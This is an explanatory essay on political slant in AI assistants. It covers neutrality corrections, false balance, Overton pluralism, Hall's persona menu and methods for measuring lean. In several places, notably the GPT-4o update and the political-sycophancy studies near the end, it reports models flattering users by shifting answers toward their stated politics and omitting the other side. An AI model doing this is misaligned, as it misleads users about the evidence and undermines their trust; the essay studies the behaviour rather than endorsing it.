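When the team repeated the survey on models released by late summer 2025, Gemini was the only major model that did not score as noticeably left-leaning, and Grok had become the most left-slanted. Democrats, Republicans and Independents all rated answers that seemed unslanted much higher in quality. This last result is only a correlation, since people who like an answer may be more willing to call it fair. The neutrality instruction is better evidence because the researchers used it to change the answers. Neither result shows what people would choose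 in everyday use, where they might prefer answers that agree with them.

In response to the first survey, OpenAI said that it designs ChatGPT to help people learn and explore ideas, "not to push particular viewpoints", and that users can customise it. The researchers replied that they had measured how the default answers looked to users, not what the companies intended. They also warned that personalisation could create echo chambers.

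Grok's results show the limits of relying on a single measure. On Anthropic's test, Grok 4 was among the most even-handed models, while Hall's respondents thought Grok leaned further left than any other major model. These results don't have to conflict, because Anthropic mostly tested whether a model would help both sides equally, while Hall's team tested what it said when asked a direct question, such as whether to abolish the death penalty. A model can help both sides equally with their essays and still answer "Yes" to that question. A developer that tuned its model only to Anthropic's test could honestly report success while users still saw slanted answers.

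The survey has its own weakness because it measures only how fair the answers seem. The answers written under the neutrality instruction contained more words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex". Those words can make an answer sound fairer without supplying the missing arguments, as the edits to the invented death penalty answer did in the previous section. Google's neutral answer on the death penalty did give strong arguments for both sides, but the ratings alone can't distinguish answers that added arguments from answers that only sounded fairer. That would require counting the arguments before and after the instruction, with a method like Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's.

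### When balance is wrong

Trying to make a model neutral can produce false balance. In February 2024 a user asked Gemini who had harmed society more, Elon Musk by tweeting memes or Hitler. Gemini replied that both were bad and that it was up to each individual to decide. Google quickly fixed that answer, but Hall sees it as an example of a problem all the companies still face. He wants models to lay out the trade-offs when a question turns on competing values and to state a conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming. The hard part is getting a model to tell these two kinds of question apart.

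Training a model on user ratings can make this worse. The survey asked only contentious questions that Hall says had no clear right answer, so a preference for neutral answers to them is weak evidence of what people would want on vaccines or election results. Harrison reports that Hall plans to test questions with clear facts, and that Hall thinks a model that simply states facts might seem biased. If so, a company that trained its model to please such raters would be training it to sound unsure of things it had good reason to state plainly. Anthropic's test carries a similar risk, because a model that honestly reports much stronger evidence for one side could lose points for it.

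A demand for balance can also lead people to avoid a subject altogether. From 1949 the US Fairness Doctrine required broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views, and critics claimed that stations avoided such issues so they wouldn't have to give every side airtime. An assistant could similarly refuse political questions. Both companies count refusals in their tests, which removes the easiest way to look neutral.

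An assistant can correct slant without giving both sides of every question equal weight. OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", and Anthropic asks for several perspectives only where consensus is lacking. These sensible rules easily handle the Hitler example, but they help less with questions such as how immigration affects wages, where people disagree about whether the evidence has settled the matter. False balance is a stronger objection to careless correction than to correction itself. Labelling has much the same difficulty, since someone has to decide whether an answer that follows the evidence should get a label.

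### Who chooses the middle

Removing a slant means choosing what position to move the answers towards, and that choice is a political judgement, which is part of why Fisher and colleagues think full neutrality is unattainable. Anthropic, for example, trained Claude on a trait about respecting "the importance of traditional values and institutions", which The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* takes as a sign that the company is moving Claude into line with current political demands in the US. The list of traits is a little more balanced than that suggests, since the same sentence also mentions "more progressive viewpoints".

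Still, the companies' motives are a fair concern. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) included the goal of maintaining the company's "license to operate" by protecting it from legal and reputational harm. A company with that goal has reason to prefer a midpoint that whichever government is in power will accept.

Hall's alternative is to base the default on the judgements of ordinary Americans. This takes the decision away from executives, and the two parties agreed in the survey more than one might expect. But in the second survey, Republicans always perceived more left-wing slant than Democrats did, although Democrats also perceived it in three of the five major models. If a company adjusted a model until Republicans saw no slant, some Democrats would probably see a slant to the right. A standard set by Americans would also look strange to users in countries where few people support the death penalty.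 And as Hall concedes, an answer that expresses no preference can favour the status quo.

Companies can ask for outside advice and still decide for themselves where to set the midpoint. OpenAI has held feedback sessions with users and civil society organisations from across the political spectrum. Those sessions might expose an obvious slant that staff had missed, but they wouldn't tell users where OpenAI finally set the midpoint, or why. This is the weakest part of the case for silent correction, because people can't argue about the choice of midpoint unless they know that someone has made one.

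### The slant that is left

No correction so far has removed all of the slant. OpenAI reported a 30% reduction in its bias score, which is worthwhile but leaves most of the score in place. Eight months later, in June 2026, a Washington Post analysis found that ChatGPT frequently presented left-leaning arguments while Gemini overwhelmingly gave both sides, according to Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026).

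Corrections can also go badly wrong. Musk vowed to make Grok politically neutral, but Hall writes that hasty changes led it to express extreme views. Hall's respondents still rated it the most left-slanted of the major models.

Partial correction may make the remaining slant harder to notice. Someone who gets balanced answers on abortion, guns and taxes has good reason to expect balance on the next topic. If the developer has fixed the first three and failed on the fourth, that expectation will mislead them. Whether this happens in practice is an open question, but the possibility is a reason not to treat correction as a replacement for disclosure.

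Removing slant and labelling it are easy to combine, and the people correcting it already do both to some extent. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall tested an instruction that reduces slant, and they also publish a dashboard of their results. Polarization Research Lab says the project is meant to "alert users" to possible partisan bias in the models they use. Anthropic promises to be open about where Claude's behaviour departs from what the company intends, for instance in its technical reports on its models. It also publishes Claude's constitution, for the good reason that people can then tell intended behaviour from unintended behaviour. Hall wants such reports to record when a model defaults to neutrality, when it asserts a conclusion and how the auditing worked.

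These are all published documents, so they help researchers and journalists more than the person reading an answer about executions. In a fuller combination, the developer would fix what it can and put a notice only on topics where a measurable slant remains. On the survey's figures, the experimental Gemini model would have needed a notice on nine of 30 topics. The o3 model would have needed one on 27, so fixing the model would have been more sensible. This approach also answers most of the worry that notices would give developers an excuse, because a developer could shorten the list of notices only by improving the answers. However, it requires a way to measure slant on each topic that gives consistent results from one test to the next.

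## The case for showing the range of views and letting users choose a perspective

An assistant can tell users about viewpoints without anyone first scoring its slant. It can set out the range of views in its answer, saying who holds each one and how many people agree. It can also let users choose from a menu of labeled perspectives, so they know which way the answer leans.

The invented answer on the death penalty opened with "Yes", used a campaigners' phrase and left out the other side. An answer that showed the range of views might instead read:

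> Opponents of the death penalty, which some of them call "state killing", argue that courts have sentenced innocent people to death and that no appeal can undo an execution. Supporters argue that the worst murderers deserve to die and that the state owes justice to victims' families. Many supporters also believe that executions deter murder, which most criminologists doubt.

This version identifies "state killing" as one side's term, attributes each argument to the people who make it, and adds the missing arguments. But it is longer and doesn't give a verdict to users who want one.

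### Wikipedia's rules for disputed subjects

Wikipedia's editors have worked under similar rules for more than twenty years. Under the site's neutral point of view policy, they must describe disputes without taking sides and attribute opinions to the people or groups who hold them. They may not present a seriously disputed claim as fact or an undisputed fact as opinion. They may write "most people think" only when a published survey supports it.

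Editors must also give each view due weight, or space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. The rule covers placement and detail as well as length, so an article can break it without containing a false sentence, just as an AI answer can lean through emphasis. Jimmy Wales, who co-founded the site, suggested a test in 2003. Editors should easily be able to find a majority view in standard reference works, and to name prominent supporters of a view held by a significant minority. Views held by a tiny minority, such as the belief that the Earth is flat, generally get no space except in articles about those views.

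Public opinion doesn't count towards due weight on Wikipedia. An article on evolution follows the biologists even if half a country's population rejects the theory. An assistant that applied the same rule would use reliable sources to decide how much room each argument gets, and would cite polls only to show what the public thinks.

Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia, criticises its current neutrality policy. In his 2002 draft, he told editors to "fairly represent all sides of a dispute" and never to imply that one side is correct. Editors are now also asked to represent views "proportionately", which gives a lot of power to whoever decides which sources are reliable. Proportionate coverage seems right for evolution but is harder to defend for the death penalty, where much of the dispute is about values and no group of experts has the authority to settle it.

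Research on Wikipedia has found that articles with few or like-minded editors are more likely to reflect those editors' bias, while articles with many editors of opposing politics are at least as neutral as comparable sources. Assistants lack this safeguard because they write each answer for one person, and nobody with opposing politics reads it first.

### Overton pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) named AI researchers' version of this idea Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, a political science term for the range of policy ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. The paper calls an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is "suggestive, but inconclusive" or if large parts of the population would agree with it. The window for a question is the set of all reasonable answers, and a model is Overton-pluralistic if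 its response includes all of them and no unreasonable ones.

The definition applies only where no single answer is established as correct. A model asked how many countries carried out executions last year should just give the number. The word "or" in the definition of a reasonable answer creates harder cases, because it allows a false belief to qualify if enough people hold it. Under Wikipedia's rule, an article would leave that belief out or report it as a mistake. Sorensen and colleagues allow developers to add their own restrictions, such as safety rules, and warn that a badly drawn window could produce false balance. As one remedy, they suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, as an opinion-spread statement does.

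"A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment" also distinguishes Overton pluralism from distributional pluralism, in which a model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If two-thirds of Americans favour the death penalty, a model matched to Americans would argue for it in about two-thirds of conversations. That is useful for simulating a survey, but each user would still see only one side.

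Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how much of the window real answers cover. They recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each of them three questions from a set of 60. Participants wrote down their own view, voted on other people's statements and rated how well answers from eight models represented their perspective, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers used the votes to sort people into groups with distinct viewpoints. They counted a viewpoint as covered if the people who held it gave the answer an average rating of at least 4. A model's coverage of a question is then a simple fraction:

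coverage = viewpoints covered ÷ viewpoints in the window

On gun control, for example, the researchers found six viewpoints. Suppose an answer represented only the call for stricter laws, which 61% of participants supported, and a mixed position, which 5% held. It would score 0.33 for covering two of the six viewpoints. The researchers also calculate a score that weights each viewpoint by its number of supporters, and the same answer would get about 0.66 on that measure. The weighted score is closer to Wikipedia's idea of due weight, although it counts members of the public rather than reliable sources.

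The eight models averaged 0.39 out of 1 across all the questions. Combining every viewpoint that at least one of them covered would have raised the score to only 0.69. On the weighted measure, seven of the eight scored lower than a hypothetical answer that satisfied only the largest group on each question. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better, but the results suggest that an answer can mention several views and still leave many readers feeling unrepresented.

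Covering more views may also make a model look less neutral. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with the slant ratings from Hall's survey, models with higher coverage tended to be rated as more slanted (a correlation of −0.41). This is weak evidence because the comparison involved only seven models and 15 questions. A plausible explanation is that a bland, centrist answer can seem fair to both parties while leaving out most of what people think.

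A model could achieve high coverage by listing every view it can generate, so *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, pairs coverage with validity, the share of the views in an answer that real people hold or regard as defensible. If people hold four views on a question and an answer presents three of them plus two invented ones, its coverage is 3/4 and its validity is 3/5. Both numbers depend on whose views the evaluator collects, and the survey suggests measuring them separately for different groups.

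Training already pushes models somewhat towards answers that present a range of views. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that the usual training methods lead models to write longer responses that combine information previously spread over several shorter ones. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a small model specifically to present multiple perspectives.

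*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with the opinions in Reddit threads and found that the models covered fewer views once a user had revealed a belief. This is a serious problem for showing users the range of views, because the people who most need to hear the other side often state their own side in the question. According to the paper's reviewers, the experiments also showed that models are bad at ranking opinions by popularity. An assistant should therefore look up a survey and cite it instead of estimating from memory how many people hold each view.

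### Which figures to give

The spread of opinion on the death penalty is hard to state in one sentence, even with a survey. Jones (2026), in *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level*, reports that 49% of American adults favoured it for convicted murderers in Gallup's latest poll, the first time support has been below half since 1971. Miller (2026), in *American death penalty support lowest in 55 years after botched execution*, reports that 45% opposed it in the same poll. An assistant that relied on Gallup would tell users that the country is almost evenly split.

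But the Pew Research Center had surveyed 3,554 adults in July 2026 and found 66% in favour and 32% against. Oliphant and Cerda (2026), in *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder*, explain that Pew now surveys people mostly online, so its results aren't comparable with other organisations' telephone trends, including Gallup's. When Pew used both methods at about the same time in 2019 and 2020, the telephone surveys showed 9 to 13 points less support. Some of the remaining gap could reflect real change, since Gallup polled after Tennessee had tried and failed to execute Christa Pike. An honest sentence would give both figures and note that they come from different methods.

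Opinion also varies with the population surveyed. The British surveys come from the polling company YouGov, and the Japanese one is a government poll described in *Survey Finds Strong Public Support for Capital Punishment in Japan*. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Death penalty doesn't deter killers, study finds* describes a 2009 survey of 77 leading criminologists.

| Population | What the assistant could say | Source |
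|---|---|---|
| US adults, July 2026 | 66% favour the death penalty for murder and 32% oppose it | Oliphant and Cerda |
| US adults, November 2026 | 49% favour it and 45% oppose it | Miller |
| Liberal Democrats in the US | 38% favour it and 62% oppose it | Oliphant and Cerda |
| British adults | 50% want to bring it back and 45% don't | YouGov |
| Japanese adults, 2024 | 83% call it unavoidable and 17% would abolish it | *Survey Finds Strong Public Support for Capital Punishment in Japan* |
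| Leading criminologists | 87% think abolition would not significantly affect murder rates | University of Colorado Boulder |

All of these sentences are accurate, and an assistant could make either side look dominant by choosing among them. Poll results also depend on how the question is worded. In another YouGov survey, only 40% of Britons supported the death penalty in general, although more supported it for the worst crimes. The Japanese poll offered "unavoidable" as the alternative to abolition, and about a third of those who chose it said they would support abolition in future if circumstances changed.

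The group whose views an assistant reports should depend on the question. Someone asking what American law should be can reasonably want to know what Americans think, but someone asking whether executions deter murder needs to know what researchers have found, so the criminologists are the right group for that question. They answered from their knowledge of the research and gave no personal opinion on the death penalty, so an assistant should not cite their 87% as expert support for abolition. In the Pew survey, 39% of the public said the death penalty deters serious crime. The difference between the two groups is also worth reporting, although the criminologists' survey is small and 17 years old.

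For the moral question, no population is obviously the right one. Philosophers have studied it, and *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, found that about three-quarters of those who answered the question considered capital punishment impermissible. But many people would deny that philosophers know better than anyone else who deserves to die.

An assistant could also slant a statement about the spread of opinion by choosing which questions to cite from a single survey. Pew found that 68% of Americans consider the death penalty morally justified for crimes like murder, which helps supporters' case. But 73% see some risk of executing an innocent person and 59% say the death penalty doesn't deter serious crime, which helps opponents' case. Since 66% favour the death penalty and 73% see that risk, at least 39% of Americans must hold both views. A statement that gave only the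 73% would suggest widespread doubt about the death penalty and omit that many of the people who see the risk still favour it.

### Whether the numbers inform people or sway them

Telling users how opinion is divided could inform them of what other people think, or it could pull them towards the majority. Research on scientific consensus gives some evidence that people can learn what experts think without simply adopting the experts' view. In experiments across 27 countries, researchers told people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Participants' estimates of the agreement became considerably more accurate, but their own beliefs and worry about climate change increased only slightly, and their support for public action did not change.

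Public opinion polls raise a different concern. Some experiments have found a bandwagon effect, in which people who hear that most of the public backs a policy become more likely to back it themselves. The effect varies a good deal between studies, and some people move towards the losing side. But when the effect does occur, it is hard to justify. Criminologists' agreement is evidence about deterrence because they have studied it, whereas the shared opinion of two-thirds of adults is almost no evidence about whether executions are right. A user who treats that opinion as a reason is making a mistake, even if the poll was reported accurately.

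This is a good reason to put public opinion figures after the arguments, so that users consider the arguments first. It is also a reason to omit the figures when the user only wants to know which position is better supported, since expert findings are relevant to that question but popularity isn't.

Leaving out figures can mislead readers when the evidence is lopsided. If an answer gives one paragraph to the claim that executions deter murder and one to the claim that they don't, readers may conclude that researchers are evenly split. Figures reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. In an experiment using economists' opinions, readers who saw a count of the experts and a comment from each side thought the experts were more divided than readers who saw only the count did. When one side has much stronger support on the factual parts of a dispute, an assistant should say so directly and give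 the other side less space.

Some users see false balance even in disputes about values. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, had Americans rate AI answers on 20 contested issues. One participant rejected a two-sided answer on school vouchers with the comment "There are not two sides of this coin". Such reactions were rare. Participants gave very low ratings to only 4% of the two-sided answers, compared with 14% of the one-sided ones. What counts as false balance also depends partly on the reader, since many other people do think that school vouchers have two sides.

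### Hall's menu of perspectives

Some users will want more than a survey of the arguments. In Hall's *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, a user asks whether the law should restrict gender-affirming medical care for minors. The assistant summarises what supporters and opponents say, and the user then asks what they personally should think. Hall expects that refusing to answer would be unhelpful and unpopular. The remaining options are to guess which perspective the user wants or to let the user choose one.

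Hall objects to assistants guessing which perspective a user wants, partly because the user can't see what the assistant has left out as a result. If the assistant infers from past chats that the user cares about trans inclusion, it may give the best case against restrictions without mentioning evidence that some treatments could harm children, or the stricter guidelines in several European countries. The user may find the answer convincing and never learn that the assistant selected it for them. Hall thinks the omitted information would be useful even to someone whose opinion it didn't change, because it would help them talk to people who disagree.

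Hall also doubts that an assistant can reliably guess what users want. People who ask about politics may be undecided, angry or just testing the assistant, so a system that guesses will tend to end up agreeing with them. His main example is from April 2025, when an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable. OpenAI soon withdrew the update and said it would rely less on short-term feedback and inferred intent. Hall compares the problem to social media, where people became suspicious once they realised that hidden inferences about them were shaping what they saw. An open menu would also fit federal guidance that permits ideological judgements that are "readily accessible to the end user".

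To show how an open choice might work, Hall built a web app that sends a user's political question to Google's Gemini, along with instructions based on the neutrality rules in other companies' system prompts. After reading the neutral answer, the user can pick a persona from a menu that includes a libertarian and a "MAGA" perspective. The app then sends the question again with instructions that describe the persona and recommend reading for it. Hall calls the app a rough prototype, and he reports no test of how people use it.

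He also sketches three ways to build the choice into a commercial chatbot:

- **Invitation within the conversation:** the assistant answers as usual, then offers a deeper analysis from a declared point of view. This causes the least friction, but users may rarely accept the offer.
- **Side-by-side answers:** the assistant shows responses from different political perspectives together. Users can't miss the disagreement, but they have more to read, and someone has to choose which perspectives appear.
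- **Persona marketplace:** the user picks a perspective before asking anything. The choice is explicit, but it is a nuisance for people who mostly ask about other things, and they may forget what they picked.

Side-by-side answers come closest to showing the range of views, but two columns can't show much of it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six viewpoints on gun control, so two one-sided answers might leave out four of them. The invitation is probably the easiest to add to an existing assistant, since it leaves the ordinary answer unchanged.

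Every version needs someone to write the personas. Hall suggests that companies could work with political groups, let outsiders publish their own personas, or base them on the texts and speeches of well-known politicians. He acknowledges that personas can easily become caricatures. Sorensen and colleagues raise the same problem for a model's ability to reflect a perspective on request, which they call steerable pluralism. They warn that broad categories may oversimplify the views of the people in them.

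On the death penalty, for example, a "Democrat" persona would presumably argue for abolition, yet Oliphant and Cerda found that Democrats and people who lean towards the party split 51% to 48% in favour of the death penalty. Among conservative and moderate Democrats, 62% favoured it. Stray and colleagues similarly found that people's positions on the death penalty barely follow the general liberal-conservative divide. A menu for this question should therefore offer "the case for abolition" and "the case for the death penalty" instead of party names.

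### Whether people would only choose agreement

Users offered a menu of personas may choose the one they already agree with and never switch. Hall cites research suggesting that people prefer personalised chatbots that share their politics, even though these chatbots leave them less informed. Respondents in his own survey liked neutral answers best, so he suggests that people may want neutrality when they think about it but still enjoy agreement in the moment.

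Stray and colleagues measured how much approval an assistant loses by presenting both sides. Their 7,434 participants stated their position on four issues and rated one AI answer on each, without knowing which model wrote it or what instructions it had. Some answers supported one side, and others had a short paragraph on each side followed by an acknowledgment of the trade-offs. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers that supported the participant's side scored about 0.75, and answers that supported the opposing side scored below 0.5. Two-sided answers scored 0.68 among participants on the conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the liberal side.

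People preferred answers that agreed with them, but on average the two-sided answers lost less than 10% of the approval. When participants rated fairness instead, the loss was no more than 2%. The loss in approval was much larger on some issues, such as abortion (26% among conservatives) and cutting police funding (14% among liberals). The researchers attribute these losses to participants' dislike of seeing the other side at all, because the two-sided answers always gave each side a paragraph.

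These results are encouraging for assistants that show a range of views, but participants rated single answers in a paid survey, whereas real users decide over weeks which assistant to return to. A small preference for agreement could matter more when people can act on it every day, especially on the subjects they care about most.

Balanced material may also do less to bring people together when they read it alone. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared AI conversations with deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefings, discusses the issues in small groups and questions experts who disagree. In the study, 4,088 Americans each chatted with one of six models. Most discussed policy proposals from earlier deliberative polls, while a control group discussed travel. On average, the policy conversations shifted opinions in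 much the same direction as the polls had.

Opinions spread further apart after the AI conversations, by about 0.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while in the polls they had moved closer together by about the same amount. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed in the polls but not in the AI conversations. The widening is uncertain because it was not significantly different from the change in the control group, but these models, which had no declared perspective, did not reproduce the convergence that came from talking to other people. A menu of personas would have to overcome the same limitation while also making it easier for users to avoid the other side.

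Hall's prototype offers some protection against echo chambers because users read a neutral answer before they can choose a persona. The marketplace lacks this protection because the chosen perspective applies from the first question. To reduce the risk, a company offering personas could keep the neutral answer first, show the persona's name above each of its answers, and ask users to choose again for each new topic. Hall wants companies to test whether explicit choices leave people better informed than quiet personalisation does, and those tests should include people who use the same persona for months.

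## Whether an assistant's lean can be measured well enough to label

Unlike offering a menu of perspectives, labeling an assistant's lean requires testing its answers, because "this assistant leans left" is a factual claim. A false label would mislead users about the slant it should help them correct for. Researchers use four main kinds of test.

| Test | What the model does | Where the score comes from | What it can miss |
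|---|---|---|---|
| Forced-choice questionnaire | Picks an option such as "agree" | An answer key, or the answers of survey respondents | How the model writes when it can explain itself |
| Voting-advice test | Takes a position on each statement in an election quiz | The positions of real parties | Everything except the verdict |
| Graded answers | Writes an ordinary answer | A person or another AI model that grades the text | Slant that the grader shares |
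| User ratings | Writes an ordinary answer | Members of the public who say which way it leans | Omissions that readers don't notice |

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's survey used the last method, and OpenAI and Anthropic grade answers with AI models.

### Questionnaires and election quizzes

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models three questionnaires, and all six leaned left on all three. On the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions, the models scored between −1.23 and −0.42 on a scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right). Another questionnaire used 1,540 questions that the Pew Research Center had already asked Americans, so the researchers could compare each model's answers with those of Democrats and Republicans. The models were closer to Democrats on 57–63% of the questions, only modestly above the 50%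 of an even split, and on 75–82% of the 293 questions that divide the parties most.

Other work also finds a lean to the left. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites a study that placed 96.3% of models in the libertarian-left quadrant of the Political Compass. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, reports that several methods show the same direction, although the size of the lean varies from system to system.

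It is less clear whether a questionnaire describes the answers users see. Rozado (2025) objects in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* that people rarely make an assistant choose from a fixed list, and that bias is likely to take subtler forms in long answers. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues collected multiple-choice and written answers on the same topics. In seven models with downloadable weights, the two correlated only moderately (0.58) and fell on the same side of the issue in 70.6% of cases. A label based on the multiple-choice answers would therefore have been a poor guide to nearly three in ten of the written ones.

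Voting-advice tests compare a model with real parties. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, used the Wahl-O-Mat, a quiz that a German public agency updates before each major election. Parties and models answer yes, neutral or no to 38 statements, which the researchers code as 0, 1 and 2. Agreement is then an average over all the statements:

agreement = average of (1 − |party's answer − model's answer| ÷ 2)

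Identical answers score 1, opposite answers score 0, and a neutral answer paired with a yes or no scores 0.5. The researchers converted each model's agreement scores into imaginary seats in the Bundestag, the German parliament, then calculated its average position from far left to far right. All the models were left of the scale's centre, by an average of 13.5% in German and 15.0% in English. Translating the statements moved a typical model by 3.5 percentage points, but not always in the same direction. The models were small or old, and their prompt included "Never explain yourself!", which excluded most of what makes an ordinary answer fair or unfair.

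Danish researchers found that two tests of this kind can indicate different leans. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026), Stephanie Brandl and her colleagues tested models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families in February and March 2026. On statements from Danish candidate quizzes, the models' answers placed them at or left of the centre, close to the Social Democrats and the green party The Alternative.

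The team then built fictitious voters from real candidates' quiz answers and asked chatbots which party each voter should choose. The chatbots recommended three parties far too often: the Red–Green Alliance on the far left, the Moderates in the centre and Liberal Alliance on the free-market right. Some models never gave the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats as a first choice. The label "leans left" fits the quiz results well enough, but a Danish voter would not learn from it that chatbots also recommend Liberal Alliance too often.

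### The Washington Post's test and a rerun

In the best-known recent test, in June 2026, the Washington Post asked six models 30 political questions each, designed by researchers, with personalisation switched off. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* reports that the models had to answer in 30 words and that a reporter then scored whether each answer gave a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both.

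| Model | Only left | Only right | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 (SpaceX) | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built Arya on "conservative principles", but, as with Truth Search, the maker's politics were a poor predictor of the assistant's answers. Grok gave only one side in 73% of its answers, yet it might be labelled close to balanced overall because its one-sided answers nearly cancel out when averaged. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* notes that Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, which matches Musk's own.

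Gemini's near-perfect score also needs a caveat. When asked whether the United States should conquer new territory for resources, Gemini was the only model to offer an argument in favour, and a test that counts the sides presented gives a higher score for doing so.

*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, an article on the forum LessWrong, reran the experiment on two of the models and relaxed the Post's conditions one at a time. This table gives the share of answers that presented only the left-leaning side.

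| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Rerun with the Post's instructions | Similar | 38.0% |
| No 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| None of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Fringe questions also removed | 15.8% | 0% |

The Post's instructions contained nothing political, only requests such as 9th-grade language and "Do not give the essay a title". The author suspects the word "essay" nudged the models towards arguing one side, though the differences that suggest this were within the margin of error. A question counted as "fringe" if fewer than 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer or fewer than 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. The conquest question failed that test.

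The word limit is the most serious flaw in the Post's design, since 30 words barely leave room for two arguments. But the rerun doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is neutral. As one reader of the post describing the rerun pointed out, a model can mention both sides and still favour the left every time. The author had two stronger models rescore the answers for preference as well as coverage, and 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left. On a third measure, overall political leaning, 67.4% were left of centre, though only 10.5% were solidly left. On that measure, 81.1% of Claude Opus 4.8's answers were evenhanded.

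The share of GPT-5.5's answers that lean left is about 16%, 67%, 73% or 80%, depending on the prompt, the questions and the scoring rule. None of these numbers is a mistake. When GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that did the rescoring, graded the Post's original answers, its labels matched the reporter's on 178 of 180. People can agree almost perfectly about which sides an answer mentions and still disagree about whether the test was fair. Users who see only the label "leans left" can't know which of the four figures it is based on.

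### How well graders agree on a single answer

Graders agree less on whether a text leans, and which way, than on how many sides it presents. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), human experts who sorted texts by political lean reached an agreement of 0.65 to 0.68, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. An AI judge calibrated on expert opinion was then compared with the experts' consensus. It had an F1 score, which combines the share of its calls that were right with the share of real cases it caught, of 0.86 on whether a text was neutral and 0.79 on which way it leaned. These scores are respectable, but a lean label depends on judging direction, where experts themselves often differ.

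Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used three AI judges to classify models' written answers as pro, neutral or anti. For models with downloadable weights, any two judges agreed in 70–78% of cases. For closed models, including ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the companies whose assistants most people use, they agreed in only 40–58%. The closed models' answers may be closer to neutral, where a small difference of opinion changes the category.

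Such disagreement matters much less for averages. Each of the three judges, used alone, confirmed all of the study's main effects in the downloadable models. But the measured rate at which a change of wording flipped an answer to the other side ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on the judge. AI judges are already good enough to compare large batches of answers, but they are much less reliable for labeling a single answer.

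### How the lean changes with the person asking

Törnberg and Schimmel repeated the 500 most partisan Pew questions with a short preface: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Without the preface, the models were closer to Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. With it, they were closer to Democrats on only 14–43%, and all six crossed to the Republican side. On the Political Compass, five of the six moved right of centre. A matching preface from a "progressive Democrat" raised the Democratic share to only 85–93%. This difference is partly a ceiling effect, because models that already give mostly left-leaning answers have little room to move further left.

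On this evidence, the label "leans left" would be false for users who mention that they are conservative. It would also harm them by prompting them to correct for a left slant in answers that were slanted right to flatter them.

Assistants also respond to cues other than explicit identity. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested questions that contained a political assumption, for instance by mentioning either the pressure that immigrants put on public services or their contribution to growth. Across ten models, opposite assumptions moved the answers 1.14 points apart on a five-point scale, compared with 0.74 points for a swap of contested terms. The models varied widely. In multiple-choice tests, a change of terms flipped the side that GPT-6 Luna supported in 20.9% of pairs, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 5.5 each switched sides in fewer than 1%.

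A single score for how easily a model's answers shift with the user's politics wouldn't solve the problem either. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models short news events with evidence for both sides. In some prompts they added a description of the user's political group, an opinion from the user, or both. AI judges scored the answers from −10 (left) to +10 (right), and the researchers measured the gap between each model's answers to left-wing and right-wing users.

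For Kimi-K2.5, a Chinese model, the gap was 15.8 points when the model was given only the user's group. When it was given only the user's opinion, the gap was 5.2 points in the opposite direction. For Llama-3.3-70B, the gap was larger for opinion (10.3 points) than for group (4.6 points). Across all 13 models, those that responded most to the user's group tended to respond least to the user's opinion.

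With no information about the user, the judges found that 9% of answers left out one side's facts or arguments. The figure rose to 28% when the user stated an opinion and to 20% when the model knew only the user's group. Answers that shift with the user's identity therefore tend to look more balanced than they are, and a judge that rates one answer at a time would have more trouble catching them than answers that shift with a stated opinion.

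These numbers probably overstate what happens in ordinary use. Törnberg and Schimmel asked for the model's "view" in their preface, and Fu and colleagues told their models to give an opinion. Most people don't state their party before asking about tariffs. The AI judges were also imperfect, since their scores correlated only moderately (0.63) with human ratings of 100 answers.

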